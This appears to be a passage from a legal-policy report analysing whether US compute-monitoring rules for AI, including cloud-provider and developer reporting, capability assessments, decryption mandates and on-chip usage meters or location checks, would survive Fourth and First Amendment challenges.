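A provider could not make a capability assessment lawful by keeping the customer's files and reporting only its conclusion. In *Chatrie*, Alito argued that the police had never seen Google's underlying files, only a spreadsheet summarising where the users had been. The majority still found a search. On that reasoning, if the government compels a provider to examine a customer's weights and report whether the model could help with cyberattacks, the examination is a search even if the provider answers only yes or no.

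A court might accept such an examination without a warrant if it served a regulatory purpose and had strict limits. The passage on warrants in *Chatrie* concerned searches for evidence of a crime, and the Court has long judged some regulatory inspections by a looser standard. But the cases that use that standard mostly involve brief inspections of business premises or records. They give little support for routinely examining the private files of customers who aren't suspected of wrongdoing.

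Customer content is most clearly protected when the government demands it from the provider. In *Carpenter*, the Court rejected the argument that a subpoena to a third party is never a search, but distinguished demands for "a corporation's own books". Commerce could therefore more easily justify a demand made directly to the developer, because the developer would know about it and could contest it.

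Bernabei and colleagues suggest two uses of on-chip mechanisms. A law requiring chips to signal that a training run had passed a compute threshold could probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge if the request was narrow. A law requiring every large AI chip to send the government snapshots of model weights, without a warrant or any reason to suspect the developer, would probably violate the amendment.

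## Testing the rule against the First Amendment

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court has long held that this includes a right not to speak. The Court held in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, and in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. A compulsory report to Commerce also makes a company say something it would rather keep private, and Lu considers whether cloud providers could challenge it on that ground. The right would belong to the American company that files the report, so the claim would not depend on whether the customer is foreign.

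Courts accept that forced disclosure can raise a First Amendment issue, but how closely they examine it varies a great deal. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests that courts use:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A law makes someone say something in particular, and no lower test applies | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
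| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law regulates commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | The law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome |

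Commercial speech mainly means advertising and other speech that proposes a sale, though courts disagree about how much else it covers. In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer's newspaper advertisement promised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so.

Many courts have since applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertisements, to disclosures such as cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. But the requirement that the facts be "uncontroversial" has become harder to meet. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California notice about state services that included abortion. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, extended this requirement to scientific disputes in 2023, when it held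 that California could not require a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

### Facts that the company already has

Lu applies *Zauderer* to the cloud rule and expects account data to pass easily. Providers already collect names, IP addresses and payment details, and nobody disputes what this information means.

An older tax case supports this conclusion more directly. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer objected to an Internal Revenue Service form that asked who had paid him in cash. The Eighth Circuit answered that the form only made him give the government information his clients had given him voluntarily, not spread a message he disagreed with. A cloud provider that reports a customer's name and payment details is in almost the same position.

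Usage data should pass too. Lu treats the time of a training run and the amount of compute it used as plain facts. *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) is a close comparison to the developer reporting rule because it concerned quarterly reports by large investment managers on the shares they controlled. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the duty to report to the SEC, applying a test similar to the lenient one it would use for any economic regulation.

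The only judgement the cloud rule's usage report required was whether a "training run" had taken place. Providers often cannot tell training from running a finished model, so their answer may be partly a guess. They can report the number of chips and the rental dates without guessing.

Lu thinks the burden would be small if the government asked only for records that providers already keep, and possibly too great if providers had to build new ways to inspect encrypted data. Lu expects national security to be a sufficient government interest, and cites a 2024 OpenAI report on hackers linked to foreign states as evidence of the danger. The hackers in that report used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation and debugging, so it shows little about foreigners who rent American chips to train their own models.

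This gap probably would not matter under *Zauderer*, but it could under intermediate scrutiny, where the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would materially reduce it. Courts would allow Commerce to rely partly on common sense. It would still have weaker evidence than California had for its greenhouse gas reporting rule, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in November 2026 after crediting studies that found emissions fell by 7 to 8 per cent under similar rules.

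A developer that reports its own safety-test results is mostly stating facts. "The model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks" is a factual statement even if the result is alarming. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) supports this. Oregon required drug manufacturers to report the factors behind large price rises, and the industry objected that the state was demanding opinions. The court disagreed because a company can state "as a matter of historical fact" what it took into account. Judge Bea dissented on this point and would have applied strict scrutiny to the questions about pricing strategy.

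Commerce's follow-up questions to developers could still violate the First Amendment if they went beyond facts, such as test results, and required a developer to give an opinion, such as whether its model is too dangerous to release. Commerce had not yet written the questions, so a court could not have judged them.

### Judging what a customer's model could do

Under the cloud rule, providers were to report models whose capabilities "could be used" for malicious cyber activity. Lu points out that a provider might have to decide what the model was for, which activities counted as malicious, and whether the model was capable of them. Without access to the customer's files, the provider could not be certain of any of these. Lu concludes that such judgements may not be "purely factual", in which case a court would apply a stricter test.

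Commerce could reply that technical conclusions are factual rather than matters of taste. In *R J Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), which upheld graphic cigarette warnings, the Fifth Circuit counted conclusions as factual if facts drove them. This supports Commerce's case for developers' reports more than for providers'. A developer that has tested its model for months can base a conclusion on the results, but a provider that sees only a bill for 20,000 chips has almost nothing to base one on.

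*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the closest case to test a government demand for opinions. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. The trial court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September, a week before Commerce proposed the developer reporting rule. It held that the reports, in which companies would be "opining on whether and how certain controversial categories of content should be moderated", were not commercial speech and that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. The court suggested that the state could instead require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

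The cloud rule shares one of those categories, disinformation. Its examples of malicious activity included generating disinformation, so a provider might have had to decide what counted as disinformation before deciding whether to report a customer. Almost any language model could write false news stories, so a provider that read the rule literally would report every language model, which would tell Commerce very little. A provider that reported selectively would have to make the political judgement that, under *X Corp.*, the government cannot demand.

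The comparison is weaker for the rule's other examples. Whether a model could find flaws in software is a technical question, and a provider's answer would not commit it to a political position. Social media companies also had a special reason to object, because moderating posts involves editorial judgement, while a cloud provider does not edit what customers do with the chips they rent. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit explained that the decision in *X Corp.* depended on the "political or ideological nature" of the answers as well as on their being subjective. On that reading, a rule limited to hacking skills would be much safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that included disinformation.

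A ruling of 9 November 2026 makes even the technical version harder to defend. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two California laws on climate reporting. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes how the court divided them:

- Companies probably must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as factual commercial speech.
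- They probably do not have to report emissions by suppliers and customers. The court said that such reports concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and are not commercial speech.
- They probably do not have to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. The court thought this made them disclose "subjective ideological assessments".

A developer's report on its own training runs resembles a company's report on its own emissions. A cloud provider's report is harder to classify. The number of chips and the rental dates concern the provider's own business, since it is a party to the rental, but the capabilities of the customer's model are facts about someone else's product. If the provider must also predict how criminals might use that product, the report combines both features the court objected to, a third party's conduct and a contestable forecast.

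The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges dissented in part. The companies also had to publish their climate reports, whereas Commerce did not require providers to publish reports. Even so, the ruling covers the state where many of the largest AI companies are based.

If a court did apply strict scrutiny to capability assessments, Commerce would probably lose. National security is a compelling interest, but the government would also have to show that less burdensome means, such as asking for a count of operations or the results of the developer's own tests, would not work. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, the courts blocked a Maryland law that made newspapers publish details of online political advertisements. The trial court accepted that preventing foreign interference in elections was a compelling interest, but still found the law too broad.

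### Whether *Zauderer* fits a confidential report

Lu assumes that a report to Commerce counts as commercial speech. That is open to question, because such a report does not propose a sale. A health warning that a state requires in a shop informs customers before they buy, whereas a confidential report on a training run would inform nobody in the market.

Under the strictest reading of the cases, compelled speech gets strict scrutiny unless it is commercial. A confidential report is hard to call commercial, so a requirement to list chips might, oddly, have to meet a harder test than a requirement to print warnings on cigarette packets. On this reading, keeping the report confidential would protect the developer's business but weaken the government's First Amendment case.

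The Ninth Circuit discussed the problem at length in *Stolfi*. The drug industry argued that every compulsory report is compelled speech, subject to strict scrutiny unless it is commercial. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny should apply only when a report makes a company express a political or ideological view. The majority thought Oregon's approach made more sense and noted that the appeals courts in *Sindel* and *Full Value* had taken it.

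They also relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. The Court suggested that the state could instead collect the figures in financial reports and publish them itself. That suggestion would make little sense if the reports were as suspect as the statements to donors.

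But the Ninth Circuit did not adopt Oregon's approach. It found that the drug reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers information about particular products, and that the reporting requirement survived intermediate scrutiny. Its discussion of agency reports therefore did not decide the case, and a later panel could disagree with it.

Keeping a report confidential also does not exempt it from the First Amendment. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state confidentially. The Ninth Circuit rejected the state's argument that the Amendment did not apply, and it applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to give opinions on what was harmful. *NetChoice* is closer than *X Corp.* to the cloud rule in one respect, since Commerce did not plan to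 publish its reports either. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court had already struck down a requirement that charities confidentially report the names of their major donors. But that ruling rested on freedom of association, and a company renting chips would struggle to show that reporting its name deterred people from joining a cause.

Commerce could make the developer reporting rule look more commercial by pointing to the government's role as a buyer. Oregon's own heavy spending on drugs helped its case in *Stolfi*. Commerce's stated reasons for the survey include military reliability, which a customer would want to know about. The same argument does not work for the cloud rule, because the government was not buying the foreign customers' models.

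A court would be unlikely to apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to report only dates and quantities. Companies already file thousands of similar reports on tax, chemical use and medical devices, and a ruling that made all those requirements presumptively unconstitutional would reach far beyond AI.

The Supreme Court may settle the question. In February 2026 the drug industry asked it to hear the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The industry wants the Court to decide what level of scrutiny applies to a "government reporting requirement" about particular products (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). The AI developer xAI filed a supporting brief in March (Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views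 On Drug Pricing Law*).

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI also has its own case. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources and approximate size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The company, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists its claims as compelled speech under the First Amendment, an unlawful taking of trade secrets under the Fifth, and vagueness under the Fourteenth.

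On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continued. On the speech claim, he started from strict scrutiny but found that the summaries were probably commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the law gives the public information it needs to choose between AI models. Citing a legislative analysis, xAI argued that the law's real aim was to root out bias in training data. The judge replied that the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that the law itself did not require disclosures about bias.

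California won, but the ruling was cautious. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but doubted that *Zauderer* applied so far from its origins in misleading advertising. He used intermediate scrutiny instead, and thought it was too early to say whether the state had asked for more than it needed. He added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

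The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). One of several briefs supporting the state, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the court should treat the summaries as commercial speech and apply *Zauderer*. The *Sanchez* ruling, issued nine days before the hearing, should help California as far as it upheld factual reports about a company's own operations, because a developer's training data is part of those operations.

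A victory for California would be of limited use to Commerce, because Bernal upheld the law on the ground that the public could use the summaries to compare products, and the public would never see a confidential report on compute. A victory for xAI would do more damage, since a court that applied strict scrutiny to a requirement to disclose the size of a dataset could easily do the same for the size of a training run. The court might also limit its ruling to laws that make a company publish information on its own website, which would leave the question about agency reports where *Stolfi* left it.

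In its takings claim, xAI said that AB 2013 would destroy the value of its trade secrets by making it publish them. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* reports that Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own datasets too general and hypothetical. A developer that objected to reporting its compute would face the same demand for specifics. Its claim would also be weaker than xAI's, because Commerce had promised confidentiality.

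*Stolfi* included a takings claim that resembles the developers' position more closely. Oregon keeps drug companies' trade secrets off its website unless the public interest requires disclosure, and it had never used that exception. The industry argued that any use of it would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit rejected this general challenge to the exception. Judge Bea agreed with that result because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained such an exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection.

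The DPA contains a similar exception for information whose secrecy would harm the national defense, so *Stolfi* would make that exception hard to challenge before a president had used it. The ruling might protect the government less after an actual disclosure. The petition to the Supreme Court also raises the question of whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectations about their trade secrets, and AI development is much less regulated than the drug industry.

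xAI's appeal does not directly concern California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. The reasoning could still affect both laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling broad enough to undo existing transparency laws and prevent new ones.

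Some parts of the two laws are stronger than others. A developer that publishes the safety policy it already follows is doing what *X Corp.* suggested a state could require. A duty to assess catastrophic risk in terms the state chooses is closer to the assessments in *NetChoice*. SB 53's reports of critical safety incidents mostly concern events, so they should be easier to defend than predictions, though someone still has to decide which events are critical.

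A court can also strike down a valid part of a law if it cannot be separated from an invalid part. In *Fresenius Med. Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a California disclosure about health coverage satisfied *Zauderer*, but that it could not be separated from provisions the court found unconstitutional. In *Sanchez*, the trial court must now decide whether the valid emissions reports can stand without the invalid ones. A compute rule that combined a count of operations with a capability assessment would run the same risk.

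### The Apple dispute and code as speech

A provider that cannot read a customer's encrypted files cannot report what they contain. If a rule required the report anyway, the provider might have to write software to decrypt the files, and the First Amendment question would then concern the software as well as the report.

Apple raised this question in 2016. After a husband and wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not unlock it. A federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. Apple asked the court to withdraw the order. It argued mainly that the All Writs Act of 1789, the statute the government relied on, did not give the court this power. It also argued that code is speech and that the order would make it write code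 it found offensive. The government answered that it wanted help with one phone and had no interest in making Apple express anything.

The day before the hearing, the government said it might have another way into the phone. A private company helped the FBI break in, and the government dropped its demand. No court decided whether the order would have compelled speech. In a New York drug case the same winter, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone, but based the decision on the limits of the All Writs Act.

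Apple's speech argument drew on encryption cases from the 1990s. At the time, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so *Bernstein* is not binding law.

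The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that source code is protected because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. But it added that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

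Courts have therefore tried to separate expressive code from functional code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare software to the plans of a skyscraper. The architect's design may be expressive, but the drawings for the lift shafts are mainly functional, even though engineers use them to communicate. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train AI models, but not the model weights, because people don't use trillions of numbers to convey ideas to each other. If they are right, a demand for snapshots of the weights would raise serious Fourth Amendment problems but few First Amendment ones.

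### Whether forced access to encrypted content is compelled speech

Lu argues that a decryption mandate would be unconstitutional. Encryption and confidential computing are part of what cloud providers promise the public about privacy, so in Lu's view the code that implements them is expressive as well as functional. A provider forced to build a backdoor would have to adopt the government's position on privacy and contradict its own. Lu concludes that the mandate would regulate speech based on its message, and that strict scrutiny would apply.

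Lu argues that the mandate would then fail because it would expose a vast number of files when only a few might relate to a dangerous model. It might miss even those few, since a malicious customer could encrypt its data with its own tools before uploading it, or divide the training among several smaller projects. Lu contrasts the mandate with the Apple order, which concerned a single phone in a criminal investigation.

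Lu cites the scholars Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt for the opposing view. They argue that purely functional encryption software falls outside the First Amendment, so an order to build a backdoor would not compel speech. Nobody needs to read the backdoor's code for it to work. *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned people who wanted to show their code to others, while a provider would write this code for a machine and probably keep it secret.

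The functional view is stronger on the code itself. A cloud provider's public statements may express a view about privacy, but the software that carries out its policy doesn't necessarily express that view too. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to hosting military recruiters because they opposed the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court held that the access requirement regulated conduct and that the schools remained free to criticise the policy. A provider could similarly build the backdoor and tell its customers it considered the law a mistake.

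Lu also assumes too quickly that protected speech triggers strict scrutiny. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was partly speech. But it applied only intermediate scrutiny to a ban on posting the program, because the ban was aimed at what the program did, and it upheld the ban. A judge could treat a decryption mandate the same way. Since 1994, federal law has also required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. That law is only a partial precedent, because it mostly does not make companies decrypt calls when they lack the key, but it shows that the government can sometimes require a company to design its equipment for surveillance.

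Lu's position is much more persuasive if the government also makes the provider mislead its customers. With confidential computing, a hidden backdoor might work only if the provider falsified the hardware's signed statement to tell customers that the machine was sealed when it was not. Because customers receive and rely on that statement, a court could find compelled speech without deciding whether all code is speech. It would also be hard to describe a forced lie as a "purely factual" disclosure.

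If strict scrutiny applied, Lu would probably be right about the result. A backdoor into every customer's files is a very broad way to find a few dangerous models when the government could instead collect usage data and seek a warrant for a particular customer. But a provider's customers would usually have a better argument under the Fourth Amendment, which protects their files directly, whether or not a judge considers code to be speech.

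On-chip mechanisms fit the functional view even better. A law requiring chipmakers to include a counter for training operations would change how the chip works, and the count would be a fact. A chipmaker would have a serious speech claim mainly if the law made it assure buyers that the chip did not report on them.

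## Drafting a monitoring rule that meets the objections

Many critics of the 2024 proposals also suggested replacement terms, which would change what triggers a report, who files it and how much it contains. Most of these changes would lower the legal risk, but the government would learn less about what a model can do.

### Replacing the capability judgement with a number

The cloud rule covered models whose capabilities "could be used" for malicious cyber activity. Georgetown researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) thought this would include any model that can write code, and therefore most of the latest language models. They also pointed out that a developer may train a model in several rounds, and that a dangerous ability may appear only in the last. Sometimes nobody notices the ability until testers probe the model or it causes harm after release, so a cloud provider could hardly predict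 it from a rental contract.

A compute threshold would replace that prediction with a calculation. BSA suggested 10^26 operations, the figure in Order 14110, and Feldgoise and Dohmen called a threshold imperfect but probably the best option. Companies could work out in advance whether the rule covered them, and providers would not have to assess anyone's model. BSA conceded that the threshold would cover some customers who were using compute for other purposes and would miss powerful smaller models.

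The threshold also goes out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told Commerce that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 in October 2024. Developers can also improve a finished model by connecting it to other software or letting it use more compute on each question, neither of which adds to the training total. MIRI still considered training compute the best measure available and asked Commerce to revise the threshold regularly.

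Lowering the threshold has drawbacks. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that a low threshold would flag more models than officials could review, and each change would need its own comment period. Commerce could avoid repeated comment periods by putting a schedule of reductions in the original rule, but the schedule would rest on a guess about technical progress. Determined users may also find ways to avoid the threshold wherever Commerce sets it.

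### Having the customer file the report

BSA's proposal that foreign customers report their own compute, with the provider only checking that they had, would remove most of the conflict with the SCA. But BSA did not explain what the provider should do if the customer had not filed. If the provider had to tell Commerce, it would again be disclosing a customer record. Heim and colleagues offer a better answer. A provider could demand proof that the developer has notified the government before giving it access to the machines, and if there is no proof, the provider can refuse to rent without disclosing anything. But a slow government office could then hold up a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, so Commerce would need to issue receipts automatically.

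A customer might also file a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer explain its plans to the provider, which would compare them with actual usage and flag any mismatch for investigation. Reporting a mismatch to the government would again require legal process or the customer's consent, so the filing could include consent for the provider to confirm the total compute used. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so officials with specific facts suggesting that a filing was false could open a criminal investigation and ask a court to order the provider to produce usage records.

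### What usage data can show

BSA would have limited the report to the amount of compute, and the US Chamber of Commerce would have added only the type of infrastructure. Either version would drop the questions about security policies and past thefts. How useful such a report would be depends on how much anyone can infer from usage data.

Heim and colleagues examined what providers already collect. Billing records, which customers can hardly falsify, show the most compute a training run could have used. Providers also record a cluster's power consumption and the traffic between its machines, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. These figures give a closer estimate of the compute and some clues about its purpose. In 2024 they expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between machines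 and little contact with the internet. A customer running a finished model for the public would exchange data with its users constantly.

Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips distinguished workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and conditions in a commercial data centre are much less controlled.

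Even an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high for reports to a regulator. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 200 largest customers are training frontier models, and that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the real cases and nine or ten of the other 190 customers, so about half its flags would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend combining the software with customers' declarations and following up uncertain cases. A provider can question a customer without disclosing anything to the government.

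Providers had not yet developed these methods in 2024, so the methods do not contradict BSA's statement that providers could not tell why customers used large amounts of compute. Even a perfect classifier could not show what data a model was trained on or what the model can do. With more development, confidential computing might let a customer prove a particular fact, such as the type of training data it used, without revealing anything else.

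### Starting with identity checks

Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted identity checks to come first and AI monitoring to wait for allies. They also thought that Commerce had not explained why it wanted to monitor training. The harm a model does depends largely on how people use it, which nobody knows until someone deploys it. Criminals had already used Llama 2, a model that Meta lets people download, so they had no need to train their own. Commerce might therefore do better to look for dangerous deployments, if that proved technically possible.

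BSA also wanted to separate the two parts of the rule, because Trump's 2021 order was about hackers who misuse American servers and Biden's was mostly about legitimate customers who train models.

Starting with identity checks would avoid most of the SCA problem. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested using the time to build a web portal for providers' certifications, which could later accept AI reports. But the government would learn nothing about training in the meantime, perhaps for years if allies were slow to agree. Commerce would also start with the part of the rule that burdens Americans most.

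Checking only the customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model would remove most of that burden. According to Heim and colleagues, these customers are so few that providers could use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. But a check that narrow would do almost nothing to stop a hacker who rents one server, and stopping such hackers was the purpose of the 2021 order. This is a good reason to write two rules for different customers, as BSA proposed.

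### Asking Congress for a new statute

Both 2024 rules relied on statutes that Congress had passed for other purposes. A statute written for compute monitoring could give Commerce clear authority, create an SCA exception for a defined report, protect the report's confidentiality and let companies challenge a demand before they face a penalty. It could also provide the safe harbours that providers wanted. The constitutional limits on opening customers' files or demanding opinions would still apply, so the report would have to be narrow. A threshold written into the statute would be hard to change unless Congress let an agency adjust it.

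The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 26 June 2026, would address part of the SCA problem by letting providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The sponsors' press release, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), states that companies are "generally prohibited" from disclosing customer content or records to the government. This is a politician's summary, not a court ruling, but it agrees with what the trade associations told Commerce in 2024.

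The bill's permission is too narrow for routine monitoring. It applies only when a provider suspects misuse, so it would not cover a report on every large training run, and a provider that never looked for misuse would have nothing to report. The sponsors also describe the bill inconsistently. In the same release, Representative John Moolenaar said the bill would "require" companies to protect national security by verifying users' identities, but the description above his statement mentions only voluntary reports.

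### How an on-chip mechanism would work

Every option so far relies on companies to report honestly. On-chip mechanisms would give officials separate evidence from the hardware. In its comments on the developer reporting rule, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommends standards for such mechanisms so that Commerce can check what companies tell it (Chaudhry 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*).

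A simple usage meter could work like this:

1. The chipmaker stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip and gives the regulator a matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot ensures that it runs only authorised software, including the software that keeps the record.
3. As the chip works, that software counts operations and notes the time.
4. At intervals the chip signs the record with its secret key, and the data centre's operator sends the record to the regulator.
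5. The regulator uses the public key to confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it, then adds it to the records from other chips.

The meter's design determines who can read its records. If the chip encrypted them for the regulator alone, the provider and its customer could not tell what they were disclosing. A meter would be easier to trust if both could read the records before the records left the building. A meter doesn't need the customer's code or data, so it would suit the limited collection that Bernabei and colleagues called for in their Lawfare article.

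The last step is difficult because each chip can record only its own work. In a run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 chips, each chip performs 5 × 10^21. That count does not show which other chips took part, or whether they were training a model or running one. To group the chips, the regulator would need the provider's rental records or data about network traffic. In a cloud data centre, the meter would therefore mainly add precision and a check on the provider. It would be more useful in a cluster that a developer owns, where there is no provider to confirm the developer's report.

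No one has publicly shown that a mass-produced AI chip would keep accurate records for years if a well-funded owner wanted to falsify them. The owner can take the chip apart, whereas a developer renting from a cloud provider cannot easily tamper with the provider's billing system.

Some designs would record more than a count. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, in a form that an inspector could check later. The developer would keep records of the training run, and the inspector would test whether that run could have produced those weights. This could show how the developer trained the model, which a count cannot, but the inspector would need access to some of the developer's most valuable information. Nobody has demonstrated the whole process on a frontier model.

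Chaudhry also describes chips that run only while the user holds a valid licence, which could lapse if the user engaged in unreported activities. Such chips would control what companies do as well as monitor it, and requiring them would take much clearer authority from Congress than imposing a reporting duty.

### Where location checks stood in late 2026

The mechanism closest to becoming law would show where a chip is but not what it is doing. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little about distance, because networks are slow for many innocent reasons.

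Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind and demonstrated it privately. The software estimated which country a chip was in from the delay in the chip's replies to Nvidia's servers, and customers could choose whether to install it. A demonstration with willing customers does not show that the software would catch a smuggler.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether anyone has illegally diverted advanced chips sent abroad. Companies would report to Commerce when the mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or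 when there was evidence of tampering. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of where every exported chip was and who was using it.

Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip, because the definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company could move chips before a scheduled visit. The criticism is fair because the wording allows surprise inspections but doesn't require them. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill became law, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

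The industry has given mixed answers on whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could be done. Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

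The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence policy act on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Negotiators may have changed the bill's terms since March. Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a different chip bill from the previous year's act.

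The March version would help compute monitoring only indirectly. It covered chips that leave the United States, so it would not reveal a foreign company that rents chips in Virginia. A chip's location also does not show what model it is training.

### Asking for more information instead

Some commenters thought the developer reporting rule required too little. Chaudhry wanted Commerce to register every large cluster in the United States, down to the individual chips, using the definition in Order 14110. Chipmakers would report large sales and identify the buyers. Data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and cloud providers would identify large domestic customers and record what those customers intended to do. Commerce could then compare the reports from developers, chipmakers and cloud providers.

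MIRI asked for more detail about each cluster, including how its chips are connected, how much power it draws and what share of its work is training. It also wanted information about customers who bought significant amounts of compute but stayed below the reporting threshold.

These requests carry very different legal risks. An inventory of a company's own chips is among the easiest things to demand, because it reveals nothing about a particular customer. The share of a cluster's work that is training is also fairly safe to request if many customers use the cluster, but if only one does, the figure describes that customer. MIRI's request for customers' details would raise the SCA problem in a rule that had otherwise mostly avoided it.

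The two organisations also wanted to know what models can do. MIRI asked for developers' internal forecasts and the results of tests on hacking, on biological and other weapons, and on whether a model could copy itself or speed up AI research. Chaudhry asked for anonymous profiles of red-team testers and the raw data from their tests, which can show rare but dangerous results that averages hide. Developers would also have to report unforeseen capabilities within a week, and employees could confidentially contradict their employer's account.

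This information is a much better indicator of danger than a count of operations, which would be the same for a model that designs proteins and one that breaks into computers. But it is much harder to lawfully demand from a cloud provider than from a developer. Even a developer's forecasts are closer to opinion than its test results are.

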